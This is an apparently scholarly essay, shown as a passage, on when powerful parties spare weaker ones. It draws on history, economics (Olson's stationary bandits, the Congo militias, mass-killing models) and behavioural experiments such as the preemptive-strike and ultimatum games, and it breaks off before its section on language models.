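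Women's suffrage is harder to explain if only threats work. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph wires, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution, and credit the reforms mostly to changing attitudes. They add that giving women the vote redistributed little money from rich to poor. The powerful seem readier to make concessions without being forced when they have little to lose.

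### Peasants and representation in Russia

Russia allows a closer test, because its government decided how much representation to give peasants in each of hundreds of districts. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, five years after warning that they might free themselves if the state did not act first. In 1864 his government created the *zemstvo*, an elected local assembly that could levy taxes and pay for schools and healthcare. The law fixed the number of seats for peasants, nobles and urban property owners in each district.

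Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared the peasants' share of seats in 365 districts with the amount of peasant unrest there from 1851 to 1863. Records of unrest are incomplete, and unrest may have had the same causes as the distribution of seats, so the researchers also used two older conditions that made unrest more likely, the extent of serfdom and the division of the population between religions. Both methods showed that peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often.

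Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this result, though it looks like plain evidence against the claim that the ability to hit back wins better treatment. In the model, peasants who can often threaten unrest should get payments instead of power. If that happened, restless districts without a zemstvo should have received more from the state in other ways. Dower and colleagues looked at the growth of rural schools and found the reverse. The link between unrest and new schools was more negative in districts without a zemstvo than in districts with one.

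The Russian evidence therefore supports the model's prediction about representation but undermines its explanation. A simpler possibility is that officials feared the most rebellious peasants and did not want to give them an assembly to organise in. The government also left the zemstvo out of some western borderlands where unrest was frequent, though the power of the Polish nobility there gave it another reason to do so. Fear of revolt may have pushed the government into reform across the empire, but also led it to grant less representation where it feared revolt most.

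Aidt and Franck show what voters did when riots suddenly broke out near them, while Dower and colleagues compare places with a longer record of unrest. Dower and colleagues point out that reform, payments and repression all become more likely when people are protesting, so finding reform at such times does not show which response a threat usually brings.

### Raid or trade

The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's article *Raid or Trade?* (1994) examines why white settlers in North America, the stronger side, sometimes bought land from Native Americans by treaty and at other times took it by force. They argue that the choice depended on what each side expected from fighting, what fighting would cost, and who would pay for it.

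Suppose settlers and a tribe both want a piece of land worth 100 to either side. The other numbers here are invented. The settlers have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15. The settlers can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting and the tribe 40 − 15 = 25, and these are their disagreement points. Any bargain that leaves the tribe with land or payment worth between 25 and 55 is better for both than a war.

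If the settlers grow so strong that they would win 95 percent of the time and lose only 3 by fighting, they can expect 92 from a fight, so they will leave the tribe at most 8. The two sides may still reach a bargain, but the tribe would give up nearly everything. When a weak party loses its means of resistance, the strong may fight it less often but take more from it, so a historian who counted only battles would wrongly conclude that the strong had become more lenient.

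Fighting in this model results from disagreement about who would win. Suppose the land is worth 100, the settlers think their chance of winning is 75 percent, and the tribe thinks its own chance is 50 percent. If war costs each side 15, the settlers expect to get 60 from fighting and the tribe expects 35. These add up to 95, so the land can be divided in a way that satisfies both. But if a national army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere pay for it, the war might cost the settlers only 2. They would then expect 73, the total would rise to 108, and no division of the land would satisfy both sides.

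Anderson and McChesney thought this helped to explain why dealings with tribes shifted from negotiation toward fighting in the nineteenth century. Settlers who had to raise a local militia risked their own lives and farms. A standing army moved most of that risk onto other people, and it created officers and officials whose careers benefited from campaigns. Anderson and McChesney compared counts of treaties and battles and found that the shift came as the army grew after the Mexican War of 1846–48 and the Civil War. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871.

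The timing fits their account, but much else changed in the same decades. Railways and migration brought far more settlers onto the Plains, and the tribes' military position worsened. Treaties are also a poor measure of consent, because some were closer to raiding than to trading. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the Southeast, against the wishes of most Cherokee and their principal chief. Three years later the army forced the Cherokee out.

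The army matters because it reduced the tribes' leverage even if their ability to resist stayed the same. They could do as much damage as before, but it no longer fell on the people who wanted their land.

### When threats bring repression

Hitting back can also make the strong harsher. Hume observed that people in ancient times admired the killing of tyrants because it seemed to deter other tyrants, but that experience had shown it made princes more suspicious and cruel. Political scientists who study repression likewise find that governments commonly respond to open challenges with force. Acemoglu and Robinson's model omits this risk because every revolution in it succeeds.

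Suppose an elite would lose 100 in a revolution. It can ignore the poor, spend 10 on repressing them, or make a concession worth 30 that removes the danger. The table shows how much the elite loses with each choice in three invented cases.

| The poor's chance of winning | Ignore | Repress | Concede | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 30 | ignore |
| 30% if ignored, 5% if repressed | 30 | 15 | 30 | repress |
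| 80% if ignored, 40% if repressed | 80 | 50 | 30 | concede |

The group in the middle fares worst because it is dangerous enough that the elite wants to crush it, but too weak to prevent that. It might be safer if it disarmed completely, provided it had nothing the elite wanted to take. Partial disarmament could be disastrous for a strong group, because it would move the group from the bottom row to the middle one.

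Concessions should be more common where repression is expensive or likely to fail, and where conceding would end the danger. An elite gains nothing by conceding to a group that will attack anyway. It also matters whether the elite can concede to some opponents and repress others. In 1832 Parliament gave votes to people with property after troops had suppressed the labourers, which required giving up less than conceding to both groups.

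The risk of repression also depends on the kind of power the weak hold. Leverage that carries little threat, such as a city wall or an ally who will fight only in defence, is the least likely to provoke it. A secret militia that could seize the capital invites repression, because the elite has reason to destroy the militia before it moves.

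## The view that the strong spare those who are useful to them

On the third view, people who cannot fight are protected mainly by their usefulness to the strong, who may gain more by keeping them alive and working than by robbing or killing them. A ruler who lives off a harvest has a reason to spare the peasants who grow it, even if they could never hurt or resist him.

### Roving and stationary bandits

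In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because another bandit will probably take whatever he leaves. Villagers who expect this produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. If he takes only a regular share of what people produce each year, they have a reason to plant and save, and over time he collects more than he could by plundering. He also gains by stopping anyone from killing or maiming his taxpayers, and by paying for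 public goods, such as peace and order, that raise their income.

Olson called this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest, and it grows with the share of output that the ruler collects. A ruler who gets a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on public goods until his last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, because beyond that point he gets back less than he spends. His subjects would want him to spend more, though a passing bandit would spend nothing. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, unlike a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers also slaughter their cattle when that is most profitable, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

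### How much a secure ruler takes

Suppose people work less as taxes rise, so a country produces 100(1 − *t*) a year at tax rate *t*. The ruler then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best at 50 percent, which brings in 25 a year. A higher rate would hurt both him and his subjects, while a lower one would help them at his expense. Self-interest therefore restrains him only from going above the revenue-maximising rate. His subjects keep 25, compared with the 100 they would have had without taxes. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire all taxed at or above that rate.

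The subjects have some protection in this example only because they produce less when the ruler takes more, which gives them a kind of leverage even though nobody organises it. If the ruler could make them work just as hard whatever he took, he would do best to take everything above what they need to stay alive. Stalin came closer to this than most rulers. By Olson's account, he found a way of taxing that let communist governments take a larger share of output than any other regime had.

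Slavery also shows the limits of usefulness as a protection, because the strong may keep useful people alive without leaving them free. A survey of ethnographic accounts found almost no mention of slaves among the simplest hunting and gathering peoples, but many mentions among more advanced farming societies. Olson's explanation is that a captive hunter-gatherer produces too little beyond his own food to justify guarding him, so people became worth enslaving once they became productive.

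Rulers take less if they also earn income in the economy they tax. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a self-interested majority that earns income in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would. In the example above, if the ruling group earns a third of the income left after tax, it loses earnings as well as revenue when output falls, so its best tax rate drops from 50 to 25 percent. If it earns half, its best rate is zero. McGuire and Olson call an interest this large "super-encompassing".

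A ruler who cares about his subjects, and values each unit they keep a third as much as a unit of his own, would also choose a tax rate of 25 percent. Low taxes alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a ruler is kind or has money invested in the country.

### How long the ruler expects to last

Once the crop is standing in the fields, the ruler could take all of it. At a 50 percent tax the harvest is 50, so he would get 50 this year, and nothing afterwards if people stopped planting. Whether that pays depends on his yearly discount factor, *d*, which is how much income a year from now is worth to him compared with income today. It combines his patience with his chance of still being in power. Taxing as usual is worth

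25 + 25*d* + 25*d*² + … = 25 / (1 − *d*),

which is more than 50 whenever *d* is above one half.

Suppose a ruler values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. If he is 95 percent sure of keeping power for another year, *d* is 0.855 and steady taxation is worth about 172. If he is only 50 percent sure, *d* is 0.45 and steady taxation is worth about 45, so he seizes the harvest.

His subjects can make the same calculation, and they will not plant if they expect him to seize the whole crop. If *d* is 0.4, they can trust him only if he taxes them at 60 percent or more. At 60 percent, the harvest is 40 and he collects 24 a year. That income is worth 40 to him in total, the same as seizing the crop. A lower tax would make seizure more tempting, because the harvest would be larger and his tax income would be a smaller share of it. So in this example, a short horizon makes a ruler take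 a larger share even if he never seizes the whole crop.

Olson thought this explained why people might sincerely wish their king a long life, even a king who taxed them as much as he could. A ruler who looks only a year ahead gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it will yield that year, and by refusing to repay his debts. He can promise not to, but no court can hold him to it. A king who expects his son to succeed him has reason to look further ahead, which may partly explain why hereditary rule was so common even though a king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

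A ruler who is safe from the weak may still be at risk of losing power. Olson argued that subjects rarely overthrow an autocrat, however badly he treats them, because each rebel bears the whole risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Autocrats fall for other reasons, such as a disputed succession, and often another autocrat replaces them. War also gives a ruler less reason to plan for the long term in any territory he may lose. A king with nothing to fear from his peasants may therefore plunder them because a rival's army is approaching.

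Disarming the subjects can help them if they are part of what makes the ruler insecure. Suppose the same ruler has a 60 percent chance of surviving his rivals each year and a 90 percent chance of avoiding a successful revolt. His *d* is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.486, and he seizes the harvest. Without the risk of revolt, his *d* is 0.54, and he taxes as usual. The fear view also holds that removing a threat can make the strong gentler, but here the ruler holds back because he expects to collect more taxes later.

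The argument also assumes that rulers want income. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that it treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximising business, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson himself thought that autocrats harmed their subjects most through their desire for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler who wants a bigger army still needs taxpayers to pay for it, but one who wants to remake society may be willing to ruin them, and security only gives him more time to do so.

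### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested whether armed groups settle where there is something to tax. The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo had lost control of large areas in the east, where militias, foreign rebels and units of the national army ran their own protection rackets. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, interviewing households and training local people to reconstruct the village's history. This gave a yearly record from 1995 to 2013 for the villages and 411 nearby mining sites.

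The test used two price rises. In 2000, the announcement of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, a mineral used in the console. The daily price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men on the road can easily see and tax it. Miners can hide gold because a day's work yields only a few grams.

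Armed groups settled where they could tax, as the theory predicts. When the world price of coltan nearly tripled, the chance that an armed group held a coltan mine as a stationary bandit rose by about 7 percentage points, and the chance that one provided security there rose by about 6. A similar increase in the gold price had no clear effect at the gold mines, but it raised the chance of a stationary bandit by about 12 points in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings. There, armed groups taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money.

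The coltan boom also brought fighting. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Coltan was worth taxing, so it attracted several armed groups at once, and residents had to live through the fighting before any winner had a reason to protect them.

Protection did not always leave people better off. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was higher by a moderate 0.24 standard deviations under a militia, and by 0.32 under army units. It did not clearly change under outside groups, most of which represented foreign ethnic interests, although these groups provided security at the mines they held about as often as regional militias did. Outside groups could apparently protect people and keep the whole gain for themselves.

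Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that militias and the army gave more weight to the population's welfare, which would be a form of care, but judging by his own figures this is probably not the whole explanation. The benefit from militias came mainly from regional ones, which villagers considered legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, close to the 17 percent for outside groups. Army units were about as ethnically foreign to the villages as the outside groups. The histories also rely on memory, though a large price shock in a known year is easier to date than most events.

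A mineral boom makes a territory more valuable but also attracts rivals who may take it, so it cannot isolate the effect of a ruler's time horizon. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) uses a military operation as a cleaner test. Before 2009 the FDLR, a Hutu-led Rwandan rebel group, controlled most of Basile, a remote district of eastern Congo. It taxed each household about $65 a year and ran courts. Armed groups of any kind attacked the villages it controlled half as often as villages elsewhere. During 2009 the Congolese army and UN troops, who greatly outnumbered the rebels, drove them out, and by 2011 the rebels had lost 90 percent of their villages in Basile. But the army was spread too thinly to guard the villages, and the rebels settled in the forest nearby.

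The FDLR then began to raid the people it used to tax. The chance that it would attack one of these villages in a given year rose from 7 to 24 percent, and the increase lasted four to five years. The raiders were mostly after property, though they also kidnapped and raped. They used informants to find out what a village owned, and they avoided villages where soldiers were staying. This does not look like revenge or an attempt to win back territory.

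The villagers had not become more threatening, and some had lived beside their attackers for years and knew them by name. The main change was that the rebels could no longer expect to collect taxes the following year. The Becker Friedman Institute's *On the Ends of the State* quotes an armed man as saying, "The bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." The rebels had also lost their income, so need could explain some of the raids. But need cannot easily explain why, even before the operation, the FDLR taxed the villages it controlled and pillaged others.

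Henn and colleagues sampled only 18 villages in Basile, but their result held up under many checks, including a comparison with separately collected records of violence. They also studied a 2004 peace treaty that brought other rebels into the national army. The state gained territory and tax revenue without a rise in violence against villagers, but the deal encouraged new armed groups to form in the hope of similar terms.

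### When the strong want the land but not the people

A ruler who lives on taxes needs far more people to work than one who lives on oil or diamonds. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models how this affects the decision to kill large numbers of another group. Killing destroys the victims' labour, so the killers lose more where labour is productive. It also leaves fewer people to share resource rents, the income from oil, gas or minerals beyond the cost of extracting them. How much that matters depends on how the groups expect to divide the rents afterwards.

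In an invented example, a strong group of 60 people lives beside a weak group of 40, and the law divides rents by group size. The strong group gets 60 percent. If it kills 20 of the weak group, it makes up 60 of the remaining 80 people and gets 75 percent, but it loses whatever it used to gain from the victims' work.

| Yearly rents | Who gets the rents | Value to the strong of each victim's labour | Rents gained by killing | Labour lost | Net |
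|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | shared by group size | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 20 | shared by group size | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 100 | shared by group size | 1 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| 100 | all to the strong | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Killing benefits the strong group only in the first case, and only if it cares almost nothing for its victims and has little to lose from fighting them. The last row is the most surprising. A strong group that can already keep all the rents gains nothing by killing, so a rule that guarantees the weak a share can put them in danger unless something also protects their lives.

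Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killings are most likely where resource rents are large, labour is unproductive, institutions limit how unequally a government can share the rents, and society is polarised (roughly, split into a few large opposing groups). Their comparisons of countries and of ethnic groups both confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. Such comparisons cannot easily separate greed from fear, because resources also give a weaker group something to fight for and a way to pay for weapons. The strong may therefore see a group living on an oilfield as a greater threat, as well as more profitable to remove.

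The same reasoning applies to some cases without mass killing. The settlers who fought and bargained with Native Americans mostly wanted land, and they could farm it without the people who lived there, so a tribe's skill at hunting or farming gave it little protection.

### People who are harmless and useless

The third view gives the strong no reason to spare people who can neither threaten them nor supply anything they want. Under the rule set out at the start, the treatment of such people depends on whether the strong's concern for them outweighs the gain from taking what they have. The Shompen are nearly in this position. They supply almost nothing to the Indian state, which wants to build a port on their island, so their usefulness would not explain a decision to leave them enough forest to live on.

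Some people in a productive population are also useless in this sense. A ruler who cares only about revenue has no direct reason to feed the very old or the incurably ill. He may protect them incidentally, since policing that protects taxpayers from murder also protects their parents. He may also help them because their families would work less if he let them starve, but either kind of protection lasts only as long as he needs the families.

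One reply is that the strong may lose almost nothing by sparing useless people. The simplest hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to subjugate one another, because captives were not worth guarding. Their uselessness as captives protected them, at least while nobody wanted their land. A very rich party could also let a small group keep its land by giving up only a tiny fraction of its wealth, and some people expect a very capable AI to spare humans for this reason.

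Land may be worth taking even if it would add only a small fraction to a strong party's wealth. Suppose the land is worth 10 to the strong party and seizing it would use resources worth 1. An indifferent party takes it whether its existing wealth is 100 or 1 million, because it gains 9 either way. If it cares enough to count the loss to the weak as 10 of its own, it leaves the land alone. Its wealth matters only if it values additional land less as it gets richer. If it is so rich that this land is worth only 0.5 to it, even an indifferent party will not seize it, because doing so would use more than the land is worth.

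The reply therefore works only if the strong care somewhat about the weak or have limited wants. Human rulers have often had unlimited wants. Olson pointed out that an autocrat can eat only so much food and live in only so many rooms, but can always spend more on palaces, armies and conquest.

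## Experiments on striking first and on insecure leaders

Fear and greed are hard to tell apart as motives in historical conflicts, but an experimenter can separate them by removing one side's ability to attack and keeping everything else the same.

### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, introduced a game that two strangers play once, at separate computers, with 1,500 yen each. For 60 seconds, either can press a red button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

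An attacker pays 100 yen and never gains any money, but may still press out of spite, to end up 900 yen ahead of the other player, or out of fear, to strike before the other player does. To separate these motives, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a one-sided version in which only one player could press. That player had nothing to fear but could still press out of spite.

When both players could strike, about half of them did, almost all within the first second. When only one player could strike, 1 person out of 26 did. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 20 percent, still far below half.

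Fear can be a good reason to press in this game. If the other player presses with probability *q*, holding back earns 1,500 − 1,000*q* yen on average, and pressing earns 1,400 − 450*q*, assuming each player wins the race half the time when both press. Pressing therefore pays better whenever *q* is above about 18 percent. About half the players did press, so a player could expect about 1,175 yen from pressing and 1,000 from holding back. The players' fear was justified, but only because so many others pressed out of fear.

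### Lower stakes, groups and rival nations

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated their two-sided game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each player started with 1,000 yen and could lose 500, so attacking first paid only if the chance that the partner would attack was above one third. The attack rate was 19.3 percent whether the partner belonged to the player's own group or another one, though the groups were based only on which of two painters people preferred.

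This experiment had no one-sided version, so its evidence about spite comes from a questionnaire. Only 5 of the 176 students said they would be happier with a successful attack than with peace. Of the 34 who attacked, 17 said they would have preferred peace and 12 had no preference. Attackers also reported more worry that their partner would press first, 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.7 for everyone else. But they answered after the game, so they may have said they were worried to justify taking money from a stranger.

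Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had 399 students play alone or in groups of three. Everyone started with 500 yen, and the losing side lost 400 yen per person. They expected people to attack groups more often than individuals, because groups seem more frightening. There were 50 players or groups in each condition, and their reported test statistics give these attack rates:

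| Who decides | Facing one person | Facing three people |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 42% | 34% |
| Three people | 72% | 44% |

Groups facing a single person were by far the most aggressive. Mifune and colleagues suggest that these groups may have thought a lone opponent was likely to attack out of fear. If so, they were wrong, since individuals facing a group attacked slightly less often than anyone else. The lone player was not weak in this game, because one press could cost the group 1,200 yen in total. A small opponent may therefore be in more danger than a large one if it can still strike first and seems to have reason to.

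Real rivalries add some hostility that fear does not explain. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 320 American, Chinese and Japanese students played against partners from all three countries. Chinese students attacked Japanese partners 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese students, and Japanese students attacked Chinese partners 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese students. The partner's nationality made no difference to how often Americans attacked.

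Players who had pressed the red button could then switch to a blue one, which cost both sides the same small amount. Most attackers in every country switched, which suggests that they had attacked for safety rather than to hurt their partner. But 15 percent of all Chinese students stayed with the red button against a Japanese partner, as did 24 percent of all Japanese students against a Chinese partner.

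It is also unclear whether people strike first because they feel afraid or only because they expect an attack. Nir Halevy found in 2017 that people struck first more often when the risk of an attack was higher. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) describes another of Halevy's experiments, which put players in different moods before the game. Hopeful players attacked 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a control group and 49 percent among frightened players. Fear that came from something other than the game therefore made no difference. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports an experiment with groups in which a dangerous opponent made people intensely afraid without changing how often they attacked.

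### How much aggression disappears

Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found a smaller difference between armed and harmless opponents than Simunovic and colleagues did. They ran both versions of the game with 140 students. About 57 percent attacked when both players could strike, and 32 percent attacked when the opponent was harmless. The instructions described the red button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, so some people may have pressed it for protection they did not need.

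Liu and colleagues then ran another round that added a blue button, which cost both players 10 of their 150 coins and ruled out any further attack. About 46 percent of the players who faced an armed opponent pressed it. Another 13 percent pressed the red button, compared with 17 percent of those whose opponent was harmless, a difference that could be due to chance. Once players could protect themselves for 10 coins, the opponent's ability to strike no longer clearly affected how many chose the more harmful attack.

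A much larger experiment found a similar attack rate. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) recruited 1,153 people in Japan and published their plan in advance. Each player had 500 points and could keep them, spend 100 to take 400 from the opponent, or spend 100 to block an attack. Players did not race to act first, and attacking gave no protection. About 13.6 percent attacked a Japanese opponent and 13 percent attacked an immigrant.

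Far more people chose to defend themselves, 41.5 percent against a Japanese opponent and 47.8 percent against an immigrant. Kashihara and Shimizu had predicted more defence against immigrants, but the difference did not pass the statistical test they had set beforehand. With about 13 percent of players attacking, someone who kept their points would lose only 53 on average, yet defenders gave up 100 points to avoid that loss. The whole 500 points were worth only 100 yen, however, so players lost little money by making a mistake or acting out of spite.

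*A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also compared harmless opponents with dangerous ones. Its 310 participants each earned $10 by adding numbers, and some could then pay $1 to destroy any amount of a partner's money. Three of 43 people did so when the partner was harmless, compared with 10 of 56 when each could destroy the other's money. That difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also did not test striking first, because destroying a partner's money did not protect one's own.

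| Experiment | Attacked when both could strike | Attacked when the other side was harmless | Share of attacks that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 50% | 4% | 92% |
| Caldara and colleagues | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | 57% | 32% | 43% |

Making one side harmless reduced attacks in all three experiments, but the estimated reduction ranges from less than half of attacks to nearly all of them. The best-known result, from Simunovic and colleagues, is the largest reduction and comes from the smallest sample.

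These comparisons can isolate fear, but their main limit is that they cannot test greed, because an attacker has no money to gain. In the one-sided game, the person with the button is completely safe, as the fear view requires, but the victim has nothing to take. In the accounting rule for when the strong attack, loot is zero and attacking still costs something, so even an indifferent player would hold back. Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, argue that people would generally rather do nothing to members of other groups than attack or cooperate with them. Players may therefore leave a harmless stranger alone without caring about that person at all.

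Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi suggest that the game could inform the dispute over Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which restricts the country's use of military force. Supporters of the article think it promotes peace, while opponents think it tempts potential enemies to intimidate Japan. The existing game can test whether disarmament reduces fear, but opponents worry about enemies who want something from Japan.

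### When attacking pays

Caldara and colleagues tested greed by letting the attacker keep whatever the partner lost. The partner was still harmless and the fee was still $1. The share of people who attacked rose from 7 to 72 percent. Those who took money took an average of $5.94 of the partner's $10, leaving about $4. This comparison is the most useful one for deciding between fear and greed, because the partner posed no threat in either version. The size of the increase depends on the rules, and Caldara and colleagues warn that fewer people might attack if they could keep only part of the money.

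The psychologists Carsten De Dreu and Jörg Gross study a longer-running form of the same problem, the attacker-defender contest. Each player has 10 units and secretly decides how many to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has not spent. Otherwise, both keep what they have left. Neither side gets back what it spends.

For example, if the attacker spends 4 and the defender spends 3, the attacker finishes with 6 + 7 = 13 and the defender with nothing. If the defender also spends 4, both finish with 6. The defender can block an attack but can never take anything from the attacker, so an attacker who holds back faces no threat from the defender.

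A defender who visibly disarmed would do very badly. If the attacker could see that the defender was spending *d*, it would take *d* + 1 to win, and the attacker would come out ahead by

(10 − *d*) − (*d* + 1) = 9 − 2*d*.

An attack that costs 1 captures 10 if there is no defence, for a gain of 9. The gain falls to 1 against a defence of 4, and the attacker loses 1 against a defence of 5. So if attackers care only about money, a defender who could show a defence of 5 would be safe, but would have spent half of everything they had.

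In the attacker-defender contest, neither side sees the other's choice, so each benefits from being unpredictable. De Dreu and Gross (2019) explain in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* that an attacker wants to attack when the other side is undefended and hold back when it is ready. A defender wants to defend when attacked and spend nothing on defense otherwise. In the preemptive strike game, by contrast, both sides do best if both hold back.

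Attackers spend more on attack than the hope of profit can explain. *On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) combined nine experiments involving 650 people. Players who cared only about their earnings, and expected others to do the same, would spend an average of 2.62 units on attack and 3.38 on defence. Real attackers spent an average of 4.40 and defenders 5.24. Fighting used up about 46 percent of the two sides' combined wealth, compared with a predicted 30 percent.

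Attackers often spent more than 6 units, which makes no financial sense. An attacker who spends all 10 can win back 10 at most, and only if the defender has spent nothing. De Dreu and colleagues conclude that some attackers simply want to win, whatever it costs them. This motive resembles Hobbes's third cause of quarrel, glory.

It is hard to know which game most real conflicts resemble. De Dreu and Gross note that in more than two-thirds of about 2,000 militarised disputes between states since the Congress of Vienna, one side wanted to change the existing situation and the other did not. That looks more like the attack-and-defence game than the one in which two nervous players can each press a button. But a state may want a change because it is afraid, for example when it seeks territory as a buffer, so the count doesn't show that greed motivated two-thirds of these disputes.

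### Leaders who might lose their place

All these games are between strangers with equal standing outside the laboratory. Other experiments put one person in charge of others and then make the leader's position insecure. The leader has little reason to fear an attack, but a talented subordinate might take over.

In *Holding onto Power* (2006), the psychologists John Georgesen and Monica Harris paired people as boss and subordinate and told some of the bosses that they could lose the position. These bosses judged their subordinates more harshly. They may have done so to hold back a rival, or the pressure may just have put them in a worse mood.

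In five experiments, published as *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), Jon Maner and Nicole Mead examined how leaders treat their groups. They gave some participants authority over a group task and varied whether that authority was secure or could pass to someone else. They also measured dominance motivation, meaning how much a person wants power over others.

Most leaders acted in the group's interest, but those who both wanted dominance and could lose their position withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from having any influence over the task. Leaders who had little desire for dominance or whose position was secure did not do these things.

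These results support the view that fear makes the powerful harsher, but only for some people. They also complicate the view that usefulness protects the weak. A skilled subordinate was both the most useful member of the group and the one most able to replace the leader, and insecure leaders gave up some of the group's chance of success to reduce that threat.

Dominant leaders stopped working against their own members when there was a rival group to beat, perhaps because they needed skilled people more than they feared them. In Olson's account of rulers, outside rivals have the opposite effect. The difference may be that Maner and Mead's leaders needed their subordinates' help to beat the rival, while a king who expects to lose a province gains nothing by leaving it rich.

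Charleen Case and Maner extended this work with four experiments in *Divide and Conquer* (2014). Dominant leaders with insecure positions limited communication among their subordinates and tried to prevent them from forming close bonds, particularly when a subordinate was highly skilled. Subordinates who cannot talk to one another find it harder to unite against a leader. Seneca's senators had a similar worry that slaves might begin to count their masters.

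Case and Maner's experiments are a conceptual replication, testing the same idea with different measures, but Maner worked on both sets. It also takes a large sample to reliably measure an effect that appears only in people with a certain personality under certain conditions. The secure leaders had little to gain by mistreating anyone, so, like the person with the only button, they could be lenient and give up almost nothing.

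## Experiments on people and language models with unchecked power

In another group of games, the powerful player does have something to gain. One player divides a sum of money, and the other can do little or nothing about the division. These games test how powerful players treat weaker ones who have lost leverage. They provide less evidence about the effect of threat, because a weaker player who can only punish bad offers doesn't threaten a player who makes a good offer.

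### Full, weak and missing vetoes

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the responder can't reject the offer, so the proposer decides the split.

In the ultimatum game, the responder can veto the proposer's offer, leaving both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer as little as possible. In the dictator game, where the responder has no veto, the proposer would give nothing. In practice, proposers give about 40 percent in the ultimatum game and about 30 percent in the dictator game, according to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. The veto therefore seems to account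 for only about ten percentage points of the weaker player's share, with the rest due to something else.

In 1996, the psychologist Ramzi Suleiman designed the delta game, which falls between the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If the responder rejects an offer, both players still get their shares, multiplied by a number called delta. A delta of 0 gives the ultimatum game and 1 gives the dictator game. With a delta of 0.9, rejection destroys only a tenth of the money. Suppose a proposer with 100 chips offers 10. If the responder rejects the offer, the responder gets 9 chips instead of 10 and the proposer gets 81 instead of 90. A proposer who offers nothing still gets 90 after a rejection, far more than the 50 from an equal split.

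Suleiman found that offers tend to fall as delta rises. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) examined whose offers fall. They first asked students to choose how to divide points with a stranger. For example, students could choose 500 points each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for themselves and 100 for the stranger. The researchers classed the 89 students who mostly chose equal splits as prosocial and 71 others as self-interested. Each student then decided how many of 100 chips to offer.

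| Proposers | Rejection destroys everything | Rejection destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Self-interested | 45.8 | 31.7 |

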